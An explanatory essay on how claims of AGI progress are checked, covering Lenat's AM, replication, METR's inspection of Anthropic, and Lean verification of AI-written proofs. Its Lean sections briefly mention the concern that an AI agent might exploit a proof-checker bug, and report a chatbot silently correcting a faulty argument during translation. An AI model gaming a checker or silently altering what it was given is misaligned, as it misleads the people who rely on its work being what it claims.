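# How claims of progress toward artificial general intelligence are verified

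## What there is to verify in a claim of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have tried to build one since the 1950s, and several companies now name it as their goal, but nobody has settled exactly how capable the machine would have to be. Announcements about AGI have included programs, proofs, test scores, new training methods, and predicted arrival dates. An outsider with enough computing power can check some of these within a day. For others, only one company has the evidence, or the wording is too vague for any event to contradict it.

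### The term and its origin

Most AI has been "narrow AI", the term Pennachin and Goertzel use in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* for programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. A chess program that beats every grandmaster cannot read an X-ray, and more training at chess will not teach it to. A general system would have to handle problems in many domains, including kinds that are new to it, and improve with experience.

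*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in a discussion of the arms races that fully automated weapons production might set off. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could take a person's place in running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

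The term spread by another route. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* recounts that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel heard of it only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001.

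Goertzel was never very fond of the name "artificial general intelligence". He pointed out that no real intelligence is general without limit, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. Introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field had to work out. That is reasonable for a young research area, but it makes claims of progress harder to check, because two people who both report getting closer to AGI may be working toward different goals.

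### Seventy years in outline

The first generation of AI researchers expected general intelligence within a few decades. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted it within twenty years. These researchers wrote symbolic programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules. One of the best known, the General Problem Solver, split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. But Pennachin and Goertzel observe that it learned nothing and that its rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could take on. Its results were real, but they did not support the separate claim of generality in its name.

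Disappointment of this sort contributed to AI winters, periods when funding and interest dropped. The name comes from a 1984 conference panel, and the winters are usually dated to roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. American funding for machine translation had already dried up after a 1966 report found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. British support shrank after the Lighthill report of 1973. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. One of them, XCON, saved its owner an estimated 40 million dollars over six years, but it was expensive to update and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. The market for the specialized computers that ran such software collapsed in 1987.

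The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter at all. The main professional group for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared and about 3,500 five years later. Budgets and headcounts can evidently move in opposite directions, and neither measures how close anyone was to general intelligence. But the subject's reputation did suffer. When Pennachin and Goertzel wrote their chapter, colleagues tended to regard work on AGI rather like work on a perpetual motion machine. The two replied that there is well-established physics against perpetual motion but nothing in known science against AGI.

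From about 2012, funding returned on a much larger scale, this time for deep learning. A deep learning system is a network of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, example by example, to improve the outputs. This approach led to large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, and by 2026 to agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to work through long tasks. A trained network contains billions of numbers whose meaning is not clear from reading them. This makes claims about it harder to verify by inspection than claims about a symbolic program, whose rules anyone could read.

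As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can do research mathematics and long software tasks, but they are weaker at work that calls for judgment. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A common measure of software ability is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator where Cotra works, later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose outcome a program or a fixed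 rule can confirm. METR also gave models the open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, tried six leading models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

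### Five claims in one announcement

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, announces in a press release that its new model has solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The company credits a new training method that it says taught the model to reason instead of recalling what it had read, and it calls the proof a major step toward general intelligence. The chief executive tells reporters that AGI is two years away, and the chief scientist says on stage that, in her view, the company already has it.

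All this contains five claims, though newspapers will probably treat them as one story. The evidence for the first claim provides very little support for the other four.

The correctness of the proof is the easiest part to settle. If Larkfield publishes it in ordinary mathematical prose, specialists have to read it, which may take months. If it publishes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that checks mechanically that each step follows) can do the job much faster. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the checker Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis and that the code compiled, which dozens of people had reported independently. Two separate tools showed that the theorem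 the code proves is identical to the vetted statement. Several checkers, some of them written by outsiders and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. None of these people had to trust Anthropic or understand the proof. Understanding it would have been hard, since Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it came with no human-readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

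Checking the proof does not verify Larkfield's explanation of *why* its model succeeded. A flawless proof could have come from the new training method, but also from a much bigger computing budget, from ten thousand attempts of which Larkfield published one, or from a mathematician steering the model at every turn. To test the explanation, somebody has to run an ablation, which means training the model again without the new ingredient and seeing whether the success disappears. It would be better still for an independent group to replicate the work from the published description. Both tests require the data, the code and a great deal of hardware, so in practice only Larkfield, a rival company or an outside evaluator whom Larkfield lets in could run them. The Riemann proof shows how little checking the proof helps here. Quanta Magazine, in Torres's summary, contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated,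 expert-guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A proof checker cannot detect this large difference in method, because it would pass the same file whoever or whatever had written it.

Checking the claim "two years off" mostly means waiting. Anyone can do it if Larkfield has set a resolution criterion in advance, which is the rule that decides whether the forecast came true. Cotra's January 2026 forecast had one. She named a test suite and a date (the end of the year), and gave a median guess of 24 hours for the best time horizon, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, and readers could see exactly what she was revising. The chief executive has given only a date, so he will be free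 to decide what he meant when it arrives.

It is harder still to verify that the field is advancing toward generality, because success at one problem, even one as famous as chess, is a result in only one domain. A check would require testing systems on many kinds of task, giving people the same tasks, and repeating the measurements over the years. Burnell and colleagues propose such a procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. For each, evaluators would set tasks that developers have never seen, a third party would audit the tasks and results, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of one score. The procedure is still largely a plan, and Burnell and colleagues report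 large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

Lee's figures in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* illustrate the case for a profile of scores across domains. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable led on software by 167 to 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. The two-point overall lead might matter to a buyer, but it is close to meaningless as a measure of which model is more *general*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

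Verifying the chief scientist's claim that AGI has arrived requires everything that verifying the claim about generality requires, plus an agreed threshold. Suppose Larkfield's system scored in the 99th percentile of the human sample on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of what people can do. Someone who follows Gubrud would want to see the system run the mine. Because there are many rival definitions and tests, two careful judges with the same data could disagree about whether AGI has arrived without either being wrong about the machine. Their dispute would partly be about what "AGI" should mean, which no experiment can settle and no institution has the standing to settle for everyone.

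### Falsifiability, and claims that are true but uncheckable

The idea that a respectable claim must run some risk of failure comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. Popper started from the fact that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. He concluded that the mark of a scientific theory is that it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out at least one possible observation.

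Conversely, a claim that something exists can be verified but not falsified. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but a failed search doesn't rule them out, because the searchers may have missed one. "AGI will arrive one day" is a claim of this kind. It may well be true, and building AGI would verify it, but no number of failed attempts can show it false. "AGI will arrive by the end of 2028" is falsifiable if the speaker has said what would count as AGI.

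Popper was writing about empirical science, so his idea needs a small adjustment for mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis rules out no observation of nature, but the claim that a particular file *proves* it can turn out to be false, and the people who ran the checkers tested that claim thoroughly.

A falsifiable claim can be verified in practice only if somebody other than the claimant can test it. Larkfield's account of its training method is falsifiable, but if the data and code are secret, only Larkfield can test it. The account might still be accurate, since wording, access and cost affect whether a claim can be checked, not whether it is true. It would be equally wrong to call the secret method fictional or established.

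METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. METR's staff saw a good deal of internal information and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers outside both organizations therefore have to take METR's word for much of what it concluded, though the reason for the redactions may be good and the conclusions may be right. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

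## When a method can be checked by others

METR's staff could read Anthropic's unredacted evidence, but most people who want to judge a method have only what its inventors choose to publish. AI researchers were already arguing in the 1970s about how much inventors should publish.

Others can check a method when four conditions hold. The inventors describe it in enough detail for a competent stranger to rebuild it. Somebody else can repeat the work and get the same result. The success comes from the cause the inventors name, which they or others can test by ablation (removing that part and seeing whether the result changes). The inventors also report their failures, including abandoned runs, and any help people gave.

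A method can meet some of these conditions and fail the rest. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from the last section, publishes the code and data for a small model that answers school geometry questions. The model scores 80%, and Larkfield credits a new "planning module". A university group runs the code and also gets 80%. A student then retrains the model without the module and gets 79%. The original score was real, but nearly all of it came from something else, perhaps the thousands of worked solutions in the training data. A former employee later mentions that the same model did badly at algebra, a result Larkfield left out of the paper. Larkfield disclosed its method and others repeated it, but adding the planning module to another program would probably help very little.

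### Lenat's AM

For his doctoral thesis at Stanford, Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM, which explored elementary mathematics by inventing concepts and looking for patterns among them. He coded it in the summer of 1975. AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists and equality but not numbers. Each concept was a record with slots for information such as a definition, examples and an estimate of the concept's worth. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, governed how AM filled the slots and when it created a new concept.

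AM kept an agenda, a list of possible tasks such as "fill in examples of sets". Each task came with rated reasons for doing it, and a formula turned the ratings into a priority. The program took the top task, gave it about thirty seconds of processor time and ran whichever heuristics applied. Those heuristics could add tasks to the agenda, so one finding could lead to the next.

AM's route to numbers began with a search for examples of equality. It found very few, because two arbitrary structures are hardly ever identical, so it looked for weaker versions of equality, one of which was "same size". AM then reduced every structure to a standard form that kept only its size, which amounts to a counting number. Next came addition and multiplication, the latter by several separate routes, then divisors, and then the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. Every number AM tried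 broke down into primes in only one way, and every even number it tried was a sum of two primes. Mathematicians know these patterns as the unique factorization theorem and Goldbach's conjecture. AM proved neither, since it had no rules for proof.

Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that the program AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close with amazingly simple methods, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

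Lenat's reporting on AM was generous by the standards of the time and included much that was unflattering. By his own estimate, 25 of the concepts it invented in a typical run were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. He told readers that the run he printed task by task was better than average. He also tested changes to the program. When he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM made the same major discoveries but took about three times as long over each. When he deleted the concept of equality, it never discovered numbers. But he postponed the most important ablation, the systematic removal of the heuristics he credited with AM's success, until the program was further developed.

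Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as a case study of a wider fault in AI research, which was that researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained. They found that the general description of AM in Lenat's thesis did not match the thesis's detailed list of rules. According to the description, AM had many small, separate rules under a simple control scheme. Yet some rules in the list began with a condition like "after trying to", which makes sense only if something keeps track of what the other rules have tried. Other rules relied on steps that the thesis never spelled out. Lenat also described AM as working without help from its user, but at three points in the printed trace (for square roots, factoring and divisors) a person gave AM a better algorithm. The description and the trace may refer to different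 runs, but a reader of the thesis has no easy way to find out.

By 1982 Lenat had read the criticism and conceded most of the details. The 242 rules in his list corresponded to about 150 in the code, because he had often programmed several as one. The obscure steps were central, since in them AM wrote and tested tiny programs in Lisp, the programming language he used. Lenat objected that his critics had guessed the right answer to several of their own puzzles, so his description could not have been *too* sloppy. This defence is weak because they could be sure they had guessed correctly only after Lenat told them.

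In their published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown called the omission of heuristics from the thesis the most serious fault and miscommunication the most common one. They also gave a new explanation for AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that small changes to a useful piece of code often produced another useful mathematical concept. On this account, much of the credit belongs to Lisp, and a reader who applied the thesis's heuristics to a subject without such a convenient language would have missed much of what made AM work.

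Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its behavior but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. That is a little hard on Lenat, who did try to explain AM's problems, which Haase thought was a novelty in a field that usually dropped projects once they had received attention. But Dietterich and Haase could both be right, because Lenat's analysis of his own program was not an independent study.

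### Eurisko and the recovered code

In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed AM's "ultimate failure" to its inability to discover new heuristics. He built Eurisko to try to fix this. It treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could modify them and evaluate the results. Lenat and Brown found this much harder than expected, because small changes to the Lisp code of a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one.

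Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a role-playing game in which players design fleets of spaceships. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat entered fleets he had designed with the program and won national competitions two years in a row, even though the rules changed in between. Everyone at the tournament could check that he had won, but not how much the program had contributed. Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, and in the morning he sometimes removed errors and heuristics that looked unpromising. Separating his contribution from the program's would have required the code and a record of what he deleted. Lenat kept the code to himself, his papers avoided the technical details, and in later decades he said he had no copy of the code.

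A copy turned up after Lenat died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame searched for some file names that the thesis gives for AM and found them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Eurisko and material for Traveller were there too. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password during his lifetime. Another enthusiast then ran Eurisko on a revived version of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes".

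This rules out the suspicion that Eurisko existed mainly on paper, but it does not repeat the work. To repeat the Traveller result, somebody would have to restore the right version of the program and the game rules that Lenat typed in, then reconstruct what he threw out each morning. AM's recovered concepts file is much newer than its other files, so the surviving set may not be the version that produced the run in the thesis.

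A programmer was able to revive an older program, the 1950s theorem prover Logic Theorist, because a 1963 technical report printed its code. He transcribed the code and built an interpreter for its extinct language. The revived program proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it, which is consistent with the historical record.

### Misleading names and unwritten programs

Around the time AM appeared, McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) about habits that made AI programs look better than they were. He described the whole field as on the border of respectability and admitted to having these habits himself.

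The most famous of them is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do. When a programmer names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, readers assume that the program understands something, and the programmer soon assumes it too. McDermott's cure, as quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether one could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, in which a program seems to know something about happiness because it stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind". If "state of mind" is renamed G1073, the program contains the statement "happiness is a G1073".

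This complaint can be made about AM. The program gave its concepts names such as "Self-Times", which Lenat changed to "Squaring". AM also recorded that a certain operation on even numbers always gave a nonempty set. AM found the pattern, but Lenat recognized it as Goldbach's conjecture and gave it that name. Lenat knew McDermott's paper and took it seriously. He had labelled some rules as heuristics for operations in general, and he accepted that the label didn't prove they were general. To test them, he gave AM some concepts from plane geometry, added no new heuristics, and watched it derive the congruence and similarity of triangles. One trial by the inventor is modest evidence, but it was the right kind of test because it could have failed.

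McDermott also mocked papers that admitted somewhere that "only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented". A researcher writes a first version, finds its faults, and describes a second version that would fix them. The description then circulates as though the second version existed. This does more harm than ordinary exaggeration, because other people avoid a problem they believe is solved.

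### Replication in machine learning

Modern machine learning has better habits in some ways, since many researchers publish their code and compare scores on shared benchmarks. But people still complain that researchers don't establish what causes their improvements, most famously Ali Rahimi, who compared the field to alchemy in 2017. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) lists replications from several areas, including language modeling and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which researchers tested whether published extensions to simpler models improved performance and found that they did not. Larkfield's planning module is a similar case.

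Forde and Paganini explain how such claims get through. Suppose a researcher predicts that a change to a model will raise its score by a certain amount. The score then ought to be

observed score = baseline score + μ × predicted improvement,

where μ is 1 if the change helps as much as predicted and 0 if it does nothing. But the score also moves with the choice of data, the random numbers from which training starts, and dozens of settings. If those can shift it by three points and the claimed improvement is one point, the experiment fits μ = 0 about as well as μ = 1. Forde and Paganini thought it plausible that a significant percentage of the papers claiming a record had no power to tell the difference. The cure is to train the model many times and report the spread.

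To address unreported failures, Forde and Paganini wanted a machine learning workshop to accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. They took the idea from medicine and psychology, where some journals do this. In one sample of 127 studies accepted this way, 61% reported negative results.

Rerunning other people's work has become much easier since then because AI can do it. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce the reported results by running the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that it was too easy to measure further progress. Such reruns can help catch wrong numbers in a paper, but they are not full replication, because rerunning the same code repeats any mistakes in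 it. The benchmark score also measures the AI system's skill, so it does not show how many published papers have reproducible results or how many come with their code and data.

For the leading models, outsiders lack the training data, the code and usually the hardware. A company could solve only part of this problem by sharing them, because a full training run is too expensive to repeat twenty times to measure the effect of luck. Researchers can run ablations on small models instead, but they then have to assume that whatever helps a small model also helps a large one.

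### Inspection from inside a company

If outsiders cannot repeat the work, a few of them can inspect it from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

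METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The opening sentence of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of this caution. It said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and did not mention well-specified tasks.

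Inspectors are most useful when they compare a company's public claims with its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes such a comparison. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is consistent with that figure, but most readers would have pictured a much lower one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning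 threshold, which no outsider could have established from the public report alone.

Inspection is a much weaker test of causes. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. That estimate is an informed judgment, which METR presented as very uncertain. An ablation would mean taking Claude away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing their progress with that of the other teams, but no company racing against competitors is likely to volunteer for this. Asking the staff how much AI helps them is easier but unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered an earlier Anthropic report, noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

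Readers also depend on what inspectors may publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. In exchange, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In November 2026, OpenAI announced comparable arrangements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

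This kind of inspection is better evidence than a press release and can partly substitute for replication. Inspectors can confirm that the records exist and that the company's summary matches them, but not that someone else following the same method would get the same result. A second inspector with the same access would help, because two inspectors who separately reached the same conclusion would be more convincing than one.

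### The claim that Claude led 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 17, 2026). Humans still supervised the work in August. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

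Anthropic did fairly well on disclosure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research that AI performs as one of three measurements the public should have, and gives a snapshot of the numbers. But the records of who did what at Anthropic are confidential, so nobody outside the company can repeat Claude's ratings. In principle, an inspector could easily fix this by drawing a few hundred pieces of work at random, having people and another company's model rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how often the raters agreed.

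Such an exercise would also test how much the 26% depends on the rating model. The figure is attributed to Claude leading a lot of the work, but the rating model may also overestimate how much Claude leads. If a different rating model also gives a figure near 26%, that second explanation becomes much less likely. If it gives 12%, the original rating model was responsible for more than half of the figure. The rise since February needs the same care, because a change of rating model or instructions between the two months could have produced part of it.

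McDermott's test also applies here. "Leads" suggests someone who chooses the question and is responsible for the outcome. If "leads" is replaced with G0034, the claim becomes that Claude G0034s 26% of the research, and the reader has to look at the instructions that the rating models followed to find out what that means. The unit matters too, because a quarter of all tasks, a quarter of all working hours and a quarter of the important decisions are very different things. A checker would also want to know how much of the work that Claude led turned out wrong or went unused.

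METR's estimate of a doubled pace cannot confirm the 26%, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose Claude took over 26% of the old workload without taking up any human time, and nobody used it for anything else. People would have 74% of the work left, so the whole workload would get done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, which is well short of double. The two figures could both be right, since staff also use Claude in work they lead themselves, but neither can be calculated from the other.

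The 26% figure could still be correct, but it is a company's estimate of its own work, with its own model as judge. Like Lenat's remark that AM worked without help from its user, the estimate is probably honest, and someone else should check it. Anthropic seems to agree, since it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and have them monitor measurements such as this one.

### The case for secrecy

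Companies have legitimate reasons to keep methods secret. A company that has spent heavily to learn which training methods work would help its competitors by publishing them. The security reason is stronger. If a method makes models much better at breaking into computer systems, for example, publishing it gives that ability to everyone with enough hardware, including people who will take no precautions. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers. That explanation fits both reasons, so an outsider cannot tell which had more influence on what METR had to leave out.

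A company may be right to keep its training recipe secret for these reasons, but they are not evidence that the method works, and the company cannot expect the same confidence as a group whose work others have repeated. Others need the method to check a claim such as "our new method taught the model to reason". The company can always make a narrower claim, such as "our model scored 90% on this test", which others can check with only the model and the test. If the model has produced a finished proof, they can check it with only a proof checker.

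A company can also keep a method only partly secret. It can let inspectors see material withheld from the public, as Anthropic did, and let them say which conclusions depend on it. It can publish an ablation on a small model without the recipe for the large one. It can also deposit its records for release in five or ten years, when most of their commercial value will be gone but the people who understand them will still be around to answer questions. White_Flame could open Lenat's files only after Lenat had died, about forty years after the Traveller tournaments.

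## Checking a result when the method is hidden

Some results come with all the evidence needed to check them, even if the method stays secret. A famous example is a 1903 talk by the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole. Mathematicians already knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. As E. T. Bell later told the story, Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without having said a word. His audience could check the multiplication without knowing how he had found the factors. When Bell later asked how long the search had taken, Cole said "three years of Sundays", which Bell could not check from the multiplication.

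Readers can check a mathematical proof in the same way, by following its steps without knowing who found them or how many other ideas failed. A working program is weaker evidence. Anyone can run a sorting program on a thousand lists, but it might still fail on the next one, and ruling that out takes a proof about the program. A report that a search found nothing is weaker still. If Cole had announced that an enormous number had no factor below a trillion, his listeners would have had to repeat the search or believe him.

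### What a proof checker confirms

Proofs in mathematics journals skip many steps that the author expects readers to fill in, and sometimes a skipped step turns out to be false. A formal proof includes every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

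In Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, the statement of a theorem describes what counts as a proof of it. A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A paired with a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Larger proofs are built from smaller ones in these ways, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each piece has the form its place requires.

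The kernel's check covers less than people often assume, as Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He posed four questions to anyone with a large body of Lean code, especially code written by AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement rather than an altered one? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

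Compiling a proof is routine unless the code is huge. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory compiling it. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The claim that anyone can check a proof is therefore sometimes true only of people with access to such a machine.

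A Lean file can compile without containing a valid proof of the intended theorem. A programmer can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", add a convenient axiom, or redefine a familiar term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Checkers therefore list every axiom on which the theorem depends and compare its statement with a trusted copy. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that the five theorems in the main file of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis rest on three core axioms and contain no "sorry".

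Kernel bugs became a more serious worry in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding them and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had never seen an agent do this unasked, but he built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. According to Huxiu, Claude completed con-leche's kernel, so Claude helped write both the proof and a program that checked it. Con-leche was one of several checkers that accepted the proof, so the result does not depend on it alone. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

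### What people still have to confirm

No proof checker can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers greater than zero. His version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But in Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

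This step was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a vetted statement of it. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof that the company Axiom has formalized with AI. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. That is reasonable up to a point, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

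Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not cover its main theorem. OpenAI's October release, which Buzzard counts as 722 papers, included Lean code for 290 theorems. In around 38 cases, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily have assumed that Lean had confirmed the main theorem.

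Even when Lean accepts a proof of a faithfully translated theorem, the *written* proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without noting the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was correct but was no evidence for the argument they had supplied.

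### Three results from 2026

Bastounis and his co-authors had a larger target, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, so the result settles one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that wording, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that he was thrilled to see the problem solved.

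OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, which GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified in 17 hours. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. At one point, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean code needs five, because the code uses a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Human referees still need to check the paper's own argument.

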